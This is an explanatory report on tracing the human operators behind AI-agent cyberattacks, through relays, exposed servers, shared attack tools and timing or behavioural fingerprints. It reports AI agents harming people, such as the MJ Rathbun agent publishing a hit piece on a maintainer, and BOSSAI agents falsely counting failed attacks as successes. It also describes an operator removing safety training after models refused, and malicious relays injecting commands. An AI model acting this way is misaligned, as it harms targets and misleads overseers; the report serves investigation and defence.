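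Microsoft dropped its civil claims against the Illinois defendant to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, and said it was preparing referrals to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. Little seems to have happened publicly since. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which lists the unit's cases up to June 2026, mentions the seizure but no arrests or sentences. It reports arrests in Nigeria over a phishing service called RaccoonO365 and prison sentences in Egypt for members of another called Fake ONNX, so Microsoft would presumably have included any arrests or sentences in this case. The claims against the four named people are still only allegations in a civil suit.

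### Resellers and relays

Storm-2139's relay ran on stolen keys, but plenty of relays are ordinary businesses that developers use to reach many vendors' models through one account. OpenRouter, a large one, reports 10 million users. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a relay usually checks the caller's own key, chooses a vendor account from a pool, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, returns the answer and records the usage. The full text of the exchange passes through the relay's memory.

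| | What the vendor sees | What the relay can know |
|---|---|---|
| Account | One from the relay's pool | The customer's account with the relay |
| Network address | Usually the relay's server | Where the customer connected from |
| Prompts and answers | Yes | Yes, if it chooses to keep them |
| Payment | Whoever paid for the pooled account | How the customer paid |
| Which customer sent a request | Only if the relay passes on a label | Yes, if it keeps its routing records |

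*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a vendor treats a relay's customers as one, as part of a study of a privacy leak in prompt caching. In prompt caching, a vendor stores its processing of a long text so that it can reuse the work. One test customer sent a long random text through a relay, and then a second customer, with a separate relay account, sent the same text. If the vendor reported reusing stored work, it was treating the two as one customer. The researchers also repeated the first customer's request to confirm that the text was still stored, and sent an unrelated text to rule out a false match.

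None of the five open-source relay programs tested gave each customer a separate vendor credential by default, and when customers shared a credential, all five programs merged them at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Relay owners cannot easily fix this by opening more accounts, because OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Anthropic by workspace, with at most 100 workspaces per organisation. The experiment measured caching, not attribution, and a relay could still send the vendor a label for each customer. Without such labels, the vendor can use little except what customers write to tell them apart.

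An investigator needs the relay's cooperation or its server to get from a pooled account to a customer. If the relay handles 30 requests a second and the vendor can supply only the time of a call, to the nearest second, about 30 requests will match. The investigator could usually identify the right one from the prompt text, if the relay kept it, or from an identifier that both the vendor and the relay recorded.

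Okta's *Free tokens for sale* contains an example of such an identifier. A reseller called Ecomagent published a sample answer on its website that included a message number in a format used by Google's cloud, which suggested that Ecomagent was buying its access there. If a customer's computer had stored such numbers, Google could perhaps match them to individual calls. Okta's test of the service returned no number in that format, so the reseller may have changed supplier or begun removing the numbers.

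Unofficial resellers are less likely to help. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models without disclosing their own suppliers, including in countries where the vendors do not offer access. Academics had used them in 187 papers, so many of the customers are legitimate users with small budgets. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. Four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results, so an investigator who starts a few months late may have no one to contact.

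Zhang and colleagues also tested whether three of these services supplied the models they advertised. Of 24 model and service combinations, 11 failed an identity test based on the answers' characteristics. Such tests are probabilistic, so a failure doesn't prove that a service substituted another model. But an agent's settings may name one vendor's model while another company, or the reseller's own machine, produces the answers. An investigator who relies on the settings could send a legal demand to a vendor that never received the calls.

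Another reseller, Poison Claude, shows how small a pool can be. It used accounts with free promotional credit from AWS to sell Anthropic's models at an advertised 5–15% of the official price, and it took payment in cryptocurrency. Okta found that a configuration mistake revealed that the reseller had 881 users. It also found that the owners had hidden one server's location but forgotten to hide another's, at a hosting company in Mumbai. That company would have a customer record for the reseller. The reseller's records might then identify the user, although someone who signed up without personal details and paid in cryptocurrency could still be hard to name.

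Some people build their own relays out of free services. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free chatbots and coding assistants into programming interfaces, 93% of them created in 2026. One turns the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot into a model for writing software. The chatbot's vendor would see those calls as coming from Chipotle's account. About a fifth of the 1,588 connections the researchers traced could select or rotate between accounts, so a single agent's calls may be scattered over several accounts that look unrelated, which is the opposite problem to pooling.

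A relay can also change what an agent does. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites research that found malicious relays in use. These relays could alter the instructions a model returns to an agent's tools. If a relay inserts a harmful command, the agent carries it out with its operator's credentials. The vendor's log would contain the original, harmless answer, and comparing it with the operator's copy could clear the operator if both still exist.

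Even a relay built for concealment does not always hide its customers. In the distillation cases, Anthropic still used request metadata to trace staff at two of the laboratories. Relays forward what their customers' software sends, which can include more than the customers realise.

### Models that no vendor hosts

Chocron and colleagues left self-hosted models out of their scheme, but criminals are moving towards using such models. Bitsight found that mentions of openly published models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply on the forums it studied. Anyone can download these models and run them on a rented server, where no vendor checks requests or closes accounts. According to Pogorelec, forum members rank the models by how readily they comply, and some members remove the safety training.

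*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack tool that shows what such models can already be used for. In June 2026, Sysdig watched somebody develop a program that identified software on a target, matched it with known flaws, wrote attack code and searched captured files for passwords, with a model making the decisions. Of the models the program requested by name, four were openly published, and three of those were small enough to run on a good home computer.

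The tool's design probably helps a weak model because it breaks the work into narrow steps. In one version, the model only proposes attacks and ordinary code checks whether they worked, so it matters little if the model is often wrong. Clark gives no success rate, and every target was on a private practice network. The tool is good evidence that open models are useful for building attack agents, but weaker evidence that they can break into a well-defended company. Clark acknowledges that the tool might have a legitimate purpose, though using someone else's server without permission was illegal.

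The developer's program used models on a stranger's server, which was running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models, with no password. Researchers have counted roughly 175,000 such servers exposed to the internet in more than 130 countries. Their owners hold any logs that exist, and an owner who left the server open is unlikely to be reading them. In this case Sysdig could see the traffic. The tool sent its full instructions with each request, so Sysdig captured far more about the agent than a victim would have. The connections came from four addresses on home or small-business internet lines in India, and at least three of the addresses belonged to one provider in Hyderabad. That provider could look up the subscriber, who might be the developer or just someone whose connection the developer was using.

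Even when the operator owns the machine that runs the model, the rest of the agent leaves records. If that part runs on a rented server, the hosting company has a record of the customer and the payment, though it may never see a prompt. Email providers, code-hosting sites and social networks have the sign-up details and login addresses of any account the agent used. In the camping retailer's case, the rival shop could still have traced the agent to the developer if the model had been self-hosted. But without a vendor's customer record, the shop would have needed the card payments or the developer's testimony to link her to the retailer.

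A seized computer may hold more than any vendor does: the model, the operator's instructions, the agent's program and a history of what its tools did. This can establish what the operator asked for, which a vendor's log often shows only in part. But police normally need a suspect and a legal basis before they can seize anything, so what they find tends to confirm an identification they have already made by other means. An operator can also delete the history, and no vendor will have a copy.

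## What do servers and attack tools reveal about the operator?

Police normally need a suspect before they can seize a computer, but operators sometimes leave one open to anyone on the internet by mistake. Several agent attacks became public in 2026 after researchers came across a server that still held the attackers' tools and results. More often, investigators can see a server only from outside. They look for details that connect it to other servers, and hope that one of those leads to a company with a useful customer record.

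### What each link is worth

As with vendor accounts, a link between servers is stronger when the feature they share is rare. The main risk is mistaking a default setting for a rare feature.

| Link | What it can show | When it is strong | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | The hosting company, which may know the customer | Only one customer had the address at the time | Shared hosting, proxies, hacked machines |
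| Domain registration | The registrar, the date, sometimes a name or email address | The registrar has payment records | False details, privacy services |
| TLS certificate | Servers that hold the same secret key | The operator created the certificate | Tools that come with a ready-made certificate |
| Fingerprint of client software | The kind of program that made a connection | The program is rare | Everyone who runs the program has the same fingerprint |
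| File path or password | Habits carried from one machine to another | It is unusual | Default names, copied instructions |
| Exposed control panel | The tool, and perhaps its targets and results | Investigators can read the contents | Other users of the tool have the same page |

Cloud companies reassign IP addresses from one customer to another, so an investigator has to find out who had the address at the minute of the attack.

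TLS encrypts most web traffic. A server that uses it presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching secret key. If two servers use the same certificate, either one person set up both or somebody copied the key. A shared certificate is therefore good evidence of a single operator, unless the key came with the software.

Client fingerprints reveal less about the operator. A program that opens an encrypted connection first lists the encryption methods it supports, and the contents and order of that list differ between programs, so the list can serve as a fingerprint. In the camping example, the rival shop might have used it to learn that its visitor was a Python script instead of a browser, but could not have used it to distinguish the developer's script from thousands of others.

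Some file paths help identify an operator much more than others. If the price monitor had printed an error message mentioning the folder "/home/ubuntu", the path would not have helped, because a great many rented servers have that folder. A folder with the developer's surname would help a lot, though someone could have put it there to frame her.

### A pivot in three steps

The DFIR Report, which publishes detailed accounts of intrusions, compared several campaigns that manipulated Bing search results to spread malicious software. Two waves delivered BumbleBee, a program that installs other malware. Another campaign, named after the software maker Ivanti, delivered a program that steals VPN passwords. The links between them make a pivot in three steps:

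1. Take the domain that the first BumbleBee wave used as its gateway, and look it up in passive DNS, a historical record of the addresses that domains have pointed to. It had used an address at the hosting company Hostinger.
2. Search the same records for other domains that used this address. Two gateway domains from the Ivanti campaign appear.
3. Check whether the campaigns have anything else in common. The Ivanti campaign named its subdomains in the same way as the second BumbleBee wave, and its web addresses contained the same parameter.

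The second step is the most likely to mislead, because hosting companies often put many customers' websites at one address. If this address had served 500 unrelated sites, the search would have returned hundreds of innocent domains, and even two malicious ones might have belonged to different criminals who had picked the same cheap hosting company. The third step reduces this risk, because the naming pattern and the parameter don't come from the hosting company.

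The pivot can fail at the first lookup if the domain uses a proxy service, such as Cloudflare, that receives visitors on its behalf. The lookup then returns the service's address, which many other customers also use, and only the service would know where the real server is.

The DFIR Report also found differences in the malware and the installer's signature. One group may have changed its aims, or a supplier may have been delivering victims to two groups. The shared features are good evidence of common infrastructure, but weaker evidence that the same people used the stolen access.

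### What agents leave on a server

Even before AI agents, an exposed server could reveal a good deal about its operator. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* examines files from an operator known as "Kim", whose work it connects with North Korea. The command history shows someone repeatedly building malicious code and cleaning up afterwards, evidently by hand. An investigator can see what a person typed from such a history, but often has to guess why.

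Operators have to explain more to an agent because it needs a goal, and their saved prompts may state that goal in ordinary sentences. Task files list the steps an agent should follow and what it should leave alone. Many agents also keep a memory, a file of notes carried from one session to the next, which may preserve details the operator has deleted elsewhere. Dashboards list results and targets, including targets nobody has attacked yet.

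The model settings name the model, which can identify the vendor. They may also contain the API key, which the vendor could use to look up the account. If the key was stolen, the investigator faces the same problem Microsoft did with Storm-2139, but the server may contain other clues to the thief.

These files can also help show which language the operator uses, provided that the investigator separates the operator's words from everything else. The Serbian script in Sysdig's AWS case was poor evidence because a model had probably written it. Messages typed by a person are better evidence. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes Dream Security's analysis of a 160-megabyte archive from an attack on Taiwanese government systems. The operators' messages were in Simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China, while the stolen government data was in Traditional Chinese, which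 Taiwan uses. An investigator who only counted the characters in the archive could have put the operators in the wrong place. Tenable cautions that the attribution rests on Dream Security's analysis alone.

Language is weaker evidence of whom an operator works for than of where the operator comes from. Unit 42 has high confidence that a Chinese actor is behind a cluster it calls CL-UNK-1068, based on the origin of the tools, traces of language in configuration files and years of attacks on critical infrastructure in Asia. It has only moderate-to-high confidence that the aim is espionage, and it has not ruled out crime. The "UNK" in the label means Unit 42 has not decided between a state and a criminal group.

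A case from the security firm Hunt.io shows why this caution is sensible. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes a campaign whose most extensive intrusion was into the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing. That is some evidence against a Chinese state operation, which the campaign's attacks on Indonesia's foreign ministry and the archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang party might otherwise suggest. Hunt.io also kept this campaign separate from one it had described in July because the infrastructure, tools and targets were different, although both involved a Chinese speaker using commercial AI models.

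### BOSSAI: one operator or three?

*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November 2026, is an unusually detailed account of an agent operation from the attacker's side. The server it describes at first looked like a badly configured development machine. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), it held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history, hacking tools, passwords and victims' data.

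Reyes (2026) notes in *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records* that BOSSAI had twelve agents, nine of them in use during the 12 days that Acronis watched. Some maintained the infrastructure, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. The agents could not communicate with each other, so the operator copied and pasted output from one to the next. He had also told them not to bother him, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope. An investigator looking only at the attacks might have thought the operator chose to skip it.

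The operator used commercial models to build the infrastructure, but these models repeatedly refused to attack anything, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. He then ran models locally with their safety training removed, so no vendor would have a record of the attacks. But any vendor that hosted one of the commercial models might still have the refused requests, which would be distinctive enough to search for and would lead to an account.

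The agents got into systems or collected data at about ten organisations, all in Taiwan, Mexico or Thailand. The headline figure of eleven countries also includes at least eight others where the operator had only scanned targets or put them in a queue. This is still useful evidence of his aims, and most of those organisations could not have supplied it.

The agents' own reports are less reliable because the agents recorded flaws that did not exist and counted failed attacks as successes. An investigator therefore needs to check their claims with the victims. A researcher's summary can also overstate what happened. Acronis' summary lists the theft of medical data, but The Hacker News points out that Acronis' detailed account of the Taipei patient system describes the records only as exposed.

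Acronis is highly confident that the operator was one person in Hualien City, Taiwan. The single workspace and manual copying are consistent with this, although several people sharing one login could leave similar files.

Taiwan's Investigation Bureau then alleged that three men had run a system called BOSSAI through rented servers abroad since April, and had sold information about cardiac arrests to funeral businesses (張, 2026, *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體*). Investigators searched homes in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan. A court ordered two of the men detained, and the third got bail.

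The police had started with a suspected fraud, according to 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026). Officers arrested a man on 2 September on suspicion of cheating bereaved families through an unregistered funeral company, and wanted to know how he learned of emergencies so quickly. They traced the three men by comparing unusual connections to the fire service's systems with other network and digital evidence. 三立新聞網's *總是快一步！無照殯葬勾駭客集團 入侵救護系統「即時搶屍」詐財不辦事* (2026) adds that the group called itself "bossjy", which resembles the name of the agent system.

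Acronis could tell from the server only that the operator seemed to want as many victims as possible, presumably for money. The police found a motive in the funeral trade, which explains the interest in ambulance records but not the attacks on Thai universities.

Both investigations led to Hualien, which supports the attribution, but how strongly depends on whether they were independent. The police inquiry began two months before Acronis published, and the police account doesn't mention the company, but Acronis may have passed on information privately. Acronis described one operator, while the police have three suspects, none of whom has been convicted. One of them may have run the agents while the others found customers or helped in some other way, or all three may have used the server. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) notes that neither investigation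 has established that all three took part in every attack Acronis described.

### Operators without names

Investigators can attribute attacks to "one operator" without knowing who that operator is. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that AI agents helped one operator automate more than 100 attacks, break into 27 organisations and steal over 600,000 card records. This activity is on the scale of a sizeable criminal group, but the description doesn't include the operator's name, location or employer.

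Attributing 27 break-ins to one operator requires evidence that connects them, such as a shared control server, a single list of targets or stolen data collected in one place. The size of the theft has to be established separately, and because agents can report successes that never happened, the safest count would come from outside the operator's files. Card issuers can confirm which card numbers are real and look for a shop where the affected customers had all used their cards.

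In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported another unnamed operator, whose agents stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) explains that the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built the attack framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. The instructions were written in Markdown, a simple text format. CyberInsider describes them as playbooks that let the agents manage scans and deal with errors as they arose.

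The network evidence in this case is misleading to outsiders because the agents' traffic left through the hacked organisation's cloud, and the agents changed addresses without human help. Someone whose credentials were stolen could trace the requests and find only another victim. Google was better placed because investigators from Mandiant, now its incident response business, worked on the intrusion. The chatbot's vendor might also have a record of the account the attacker used, though the attacker may have stolen that account too.

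According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), Google describes the attacker as financially motivated, which does not establish who the attacker is.

If the playbooks' text, including its mistakes, later appeared on another server, the two copies would very likely have a common source. But text files are easy to copy, so that source might be a third person who wrote the playbook and shared it.

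Google also reported an exposed dashboard called "Recon" but did not tie it to the operator of the six-hour theft. OffSeq (2026), in an automated summary of the report, likewise lists an exposed control server with more than 23,800 stolen secrets separately from that campaign. Large numbers of stolen credentials are not enough to link these findings to one operator, because many criminals want credentials and many now use agents to get them.

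A server that both operations used, or a private password that appeared in both, would be a stronger link. Finding credentials from the six-hour theft on the dashboard would be weaker evidence, because thieves sell credentials and the dashboard could belong to a buyer. Without a strong link, keeping the operations as two unnamed clusters is more useful than merging them by mistake, because a wrong merger would attribute each operator's motives, victims and habits to the other.

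### Why a shared tool does not mean a shared operator

Anyone can download CyberStrikeAI, open-source software for testing a system's defences. It appeared in the AWS intrusion that Elastic reconstructed and in earlier attacks on Fortinet firewalls. In October 2026 somebody used it mainly against organisations in Japan. Nothing about the tool itself suggests that the same people carried out all of these attacks.

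The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports on TrendAI's study of three exposed servers used in attacks on Japan. Only one ran CyberStrikeAI, whose 44 agents divided up the work, from finding weaknesses to writing reports. They had tested at least 19 identifiable organisations, at least 16 of them Japanese, and written a report on each in the same format, with an index of evidence.

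TrendAI attributes the consistency of these reports to the platform, so another CyberStrikeAI user could produce the same ones. That makes it weaker evidence of a disciplined operator than it would once have been. The operator's own habits are more likely to show in things the platform didn't decide, such as the choice of targets, changes to the settings and commands typed by hand.

People did more of the work on the other two servers. One held traces of a 24-day campaign in August and September. A person led those attacks with help from a language model and seemed to want cheap computing power for AI. The other server belonged to an experienced operator who had run at least six campaigns since January and used AI only to develop tools. This operator's way of automating attacks and keeping evidence is more useful for comparison because it developed over months of the person's own work.

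TrendAI found no evidence that the three cases had a common operator. It also treated them as separate from earlier attacks on Japan and South Korea that used ARTEX, another AI tool for finding and exploiting weaknesses. The country and the general method were the same, but unrelated attackers often share both.

The AI hacking tool ARTEX quickly spread beyond its developer's control. According to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), a developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub on 26 July 2026, and attackers were using it by August at the latest. The developer withdrew it around 8 October, but an FBI alert on 13 November warned that copies were still in use, including modified versions and a paid edition called ARTEX PRO.

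The victims included South Korean financial institutions, from which attackers took information on about 67,000 people. Another intrusion, into ConnectWise's cloud backup service, led to attempted logins at more than 2,250 customer accounts. Autumn-27, whom *The Wall Street Journal* has identified as a Chinese engineer, denied any connection to the attacks and said ARTEX was for learning, research and authorised testing. A guilty author and an innocent one would both be expected to deny it. Publishing ARTEX is evidence only that Autumn-27 wrote it. Anyone could download the tool for ten weeks, so linking its author to an attack would take the same evidence as linking any other user.

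Small differences between copies of an attack tool can narrow the search for its operator. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 samples of ARTEX and sorted them into 11 families of modified versions. Some had new names, and others had harmless-looking page titles as a disguise. Two attacks that use the same rare version are more closely connected than two that merely use ARTEX, although a whole group of customers or forum members may have that version. The model settings may be more informative, because ARTEX contains no AI model and its users have to connect one. Two installations with the same private API key would be much harder to explain as coincidence.

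Even finding the owner of an ARTEX server may not identify the attacker. One ready-made copy of ARTEX, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. In early November, 62 installations visible on the internet were running this version. Nobody has publicly reported an attack through the backdoor, but the owner of one of those servers could plausibly say that somebody else had used the server. An investigator would have to compare the owner's logins and prompts with the times of the attack, and look for signs that an outsider had used the backdoor.

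ARTEX PRO may offer a better lead than the free copies. Neither the FBI nor Google named its seller, but the seller has probably dealt with each buyer and may have payment records or messages that would show who bought the tool. Investigators could then compare the buyers with the customer records for servers used in the attacks.

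## What can timing and behaviour show?

Investigators who have no customer records can still study how an agent behaved: when it acted, how fast, and how it typed, scrolled and clicked. Such evidence may help with four questions:

1. Did an agent or a person do this?
2. Did the same agent leave both of these traces?
3. Which language model is choosing the agent's actions?
4. Who runs the agent?

Timing and behaviour give weaker evidence for the later questions on the list. Nobody types for two days without sleep, so timing can sometimes settle the first question with little other evidence. But many customers use the same agent software and model, and an agent scrolls in much the same way whoever pays for it, so its behaviour is weaker evidence of who runs it. All four questions came up in February 2026, when an agent publicly attacked a volunteer programmer.

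### MJ Rathbun

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The software developer Willison (2026) describes how a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered the project a small performance improvement. Shambaugh rejected the code, which was clearly AI-generated. The account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for AI agents. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about him. According to AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun*, the post accused him of bias and "gatekeeping" and made claims that he disputed.

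Shambaugh investigated the agent in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He asked for help analysing its activity, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, sent a spreadsheet showing how to do it. Shambaugh then collected a fuller set of GitHub records. The agent's account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening until Friday morning. The agent published its attack on him eight hours into this 59-hour stretch.

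Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. It is strong evidence against one person doing all the work by hand. It is weaker evidence about whether the operator ordered the attack, because a person could easily have been awake eight hours in, and the operator could have sent the agent an instruction without leaving a trace on GitHub.

Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day. Quiet hours in such a plot may indicate a human suspect's time zone, but he thinks this one mostly showed when American GitHub users were active, because the agent spent much of its time responding to other people. Leaving out the replies might not have helped much, because the agent's unprompted actions may also have followed a timetable. The operator later explained that the agent set its own scheduled reminders to check mentions and look for projects.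 The times of the operator's own messages would have been a better guide to their time zone, but those were private.

Nobody had yet claimed the agent, so Shambaugh asked OpenClaw users to check whether it was theirs. A claimant could remain anonymous, but had to send him a unique key and then post the same key on one of Rathbun's accounts. This is a good way to exclude people who only want attention, but it shows control of an account rather than a legal identity. The agent also answered strangers, so one of them might have passed the test by persuading it to post a key.

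Someone came forward anonymously as the agent's operator in mid-February, as reported in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. According to their account in a follow-up post on The Shamblog, they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They supervised it with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

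The operator was never publicly named. Shambaugh found clues to the person's location and demographic but withheld them because he did not want a witch hunt. The AI Incident Database entry identifies neither the operator nor the underlying model.

He did not consider the person's story verified either, and he did not say in his post whether they had passed the key test. They could evidently publish on the agent's blog, and the "soul document" they shared, a file of instructions that defines the agent's personality, matched a copy the agent had posted, except that the agent's copy lacked the last few lines. This makes it likely that the person controlled the agent, but they could still have invented their account of what they told it to do.

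The writing also helps separate the operator's words from the agent's, although the same clues would fit a great many people. The operator's post had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts had straight ones, which suggests that the operator wrote in a word processor and pasted the text. The soul document mixed typical AI prose with lines such as "Your a scientific programming God!", which seem more likely to be a person's.

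Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no autonomous agent and a person wrote the post or prompted it in a chat. He considered the last possibility partly because of a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He overstates what the study measured when he describes it as estimating that 54% of the activity there came from people posing as bots.

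### Gaps between posts on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Several posts, including claims of consciousness and manifestos against humanity, soon made international news. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate posts that agents made on their own from those that people had prompted.

The method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes an agent to read the forum and decide whether to post. Moltbook's instructions set the interval at four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, and that a person stepping in would make them uneven.

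Li measured how regularly an account posts using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Suppose an agent posts five times, with gaps of 4, 4, 4.5 and 3.5 hours. The average gap is 4 hours and the coefficient is about 0.1. Another agent, with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, has the same average but a coefficient of about 1.4. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

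The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over 14 days. Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts required for classification, so the other 82% remained unclassified. Of these 9,838 more active accounts, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as neither. The human-influenced group includes real agents whose owners sometimes told them what to post.

Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on. The classification also showed no association with promotional language or with the characteristics of the Twitter accounts that owned the agents. The main check used a shutdown, after which Moltbook reset every agent's credentials and owners had to reconnect them. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

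This is weak support, because an agent that returned quickly had an attentive owner, who may then have left it to run by itself. Li also gives conflicting accounts of the restart, saying both that human-influenced agents returned first and that autonomous agents resumed before people re-engaged because they needed no manual reconfiguration. The length of the shutdown is unclear too, since Li calls it 44 hours but gives start and end times nearly 68 hours apart.

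A shutdown can also distort the measure. Thirty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours give a coefficient of about 1.3, so an agent nobody had touched would count as human-influenced unless the calculation left out the shutdown. A weekend with the owner's computer off would have a similar effect.

*Form Without Function* (2026) provides further evidence against treating irregular timing as a sign of a human. Of the 100 most active Moltbook agents still posting near the end of its data collection, 99 were irregular by its own cut-off of 0.7, yet their median gaps were under four minutes. The busiest had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too short for a person to be typing. The comparison with Li's study is imperfect because this one counted comments as well as posts and looked only at very busy accounts. But it shows that software can easily be irregular,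 for example when it responds to other users, as Rathbun did. Irregular activity is therefore poor evidence of a person, although very regular activity around the clock is good evidence of automation.

### How agents type, scroll and click

Besides logging the times of a visitor's requests, a website can use a script on the page to record typing, scrolling and mouse movements. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that does this and ran seven browsing agents on it for 1,000 sessions each. The agents, which included OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, booked flights, shopped and wrote forum posts, and 56 students did the same tasks.

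The agents did little to imitate human behaviour. Their pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' moved in continuous paths. Some agents pasted whole passages. Manus, an agent owned by Meta, averaged 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes. Skyvern, an open-source agent, repeatedly typed text, deleted it and typed something equivalent.

The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. They measured its accuracy with F1, a score that combines the share of its identifications that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A classifier that makes no mistakes scores 1. This one scored 0.999 at telling the seven agents and the students apart using behaviour alone. It scored only 0.82 using characteristics of the browser and computer, partly because three of the agents looked identical when they ran on the same Mac.

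The behavioural score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 when the researchers tested the classifier on a task it had not seen in training. Adding the browser characteristics raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. However, those characteristics largely reflected the machines the agents ran on, so some of the improvement probably came from recognising the test computers.

An unfamiliar agent is a bigger problem because the classifier must label every visitor as one of the seven agents or as human, so it will mislabel an eighth agent. Wang and colleagues think the difference between agents and people may carry over to new agents better than the differences among agents, which is plausible but untested.

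In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment with six agents, 30 people and three traditional web crawlers, which are programs that follow links automatically. Each agent and crawler made 30 visits. Timing alone identified the visitor 85.7% of the time, though it was poor at recognising people. Behaviour on the page identified the agents and people without error.

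Network features were less useful. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents made nearly identical connections, and the classifier never identified Gemini from the encryption settings or request headers. It recognised people well from these features, but all 30 had used the researchers' laptop, so it may partly have learned to recognise the laptop. After a visitor's first three requests, the combined features gave an F1 of only a little over 0.6, so a website that wanted to block a particular agent would often have to decide before it had good evidence.

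Neither team tested agents designed to imitate people. Kang and colleagues also did not test newer versions of the same agents, and an update could change any of these behaviours. Existing defences can be even weaker. Cloudflare's free bot-blocking tool fully blocked only one of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tried, Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself.

If the camping shop's price monitor only downloaded pages, it would leave little of this evidence. The crawlers in Kang and colleagues' experiment never ran the recording script, so they left no clicks or keystrokes. Their network connections made them easy to recognise as crawlers, but speed and network features often can't show whether a language model is directing a program. The burst of 56 cloud requests in 141 milliseconds didn't show this either.

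### One agent or several?

These experiments identify a product, such as ChatGPT Agent, that many people may be using. To link two traces to one deployment, investigators need more specific evidence, such as coordinated timing.

Li found an example among four Moltbook accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of those collected in the first part of the study. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Almost all of their dated comments were posted on 5 February. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, probably with a script that went through the posts and commented from each account in turn.

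The text of the comments was more varied than the average account's, which Li acknowledges counts against a single operator, though someone could have given each account different prompts. Independent bots watching the same list of new posts might also comment within seconds of each other. One could test this by measuring the gaps between other fast commenters on the same posts. If those gaps were typically several minutes, the 12-second gap would be much stronger evidence of a single operator. For now, it is reasonable to group the four accounts together, but their operator is unknown.

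One person running several accounts would not have been unusual on Moltbook. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind its claimed 1.5 million agents. Moltbook's database was also open to outsiders, who could post as any agent, so even a distinctive account might have contained someone else's posts.

### Which model is driving the agent?

An investigator who identified the model behind an agent would know which vendor to ask for records. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website could identify the model from the agent's clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and pauses. They connected 14 models to the same agent software and gave them research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon, 1,050 in all. They then used a classifier to try to identify the model behind each session.

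It did far better than chance, mainly because models pause for different lengths of time before acting. The average F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set of tasks, and a few models scored above 0.95. But the results depended heavily on training conditions that an investigator may not be able to reproduce:

| What differed from the training sessions | Models compared | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
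| Nothing except the individual questions | 14 | 0.73–0.79 |
| The set of tasks, on the same website | 14 | 0.41–0.56 |
| The website | 14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| The agent software | 6 | 0.10–0.21 |

Guessing among six models would give about 0.17, so the classifier was essentially unable to identify the model once the agent software changed. Training on sessions from both programs restored the score to between 0.74 and 0.81. An investigator would therefore need example sessions from the suspect's software, which are hard to get if the suspect wrote it.

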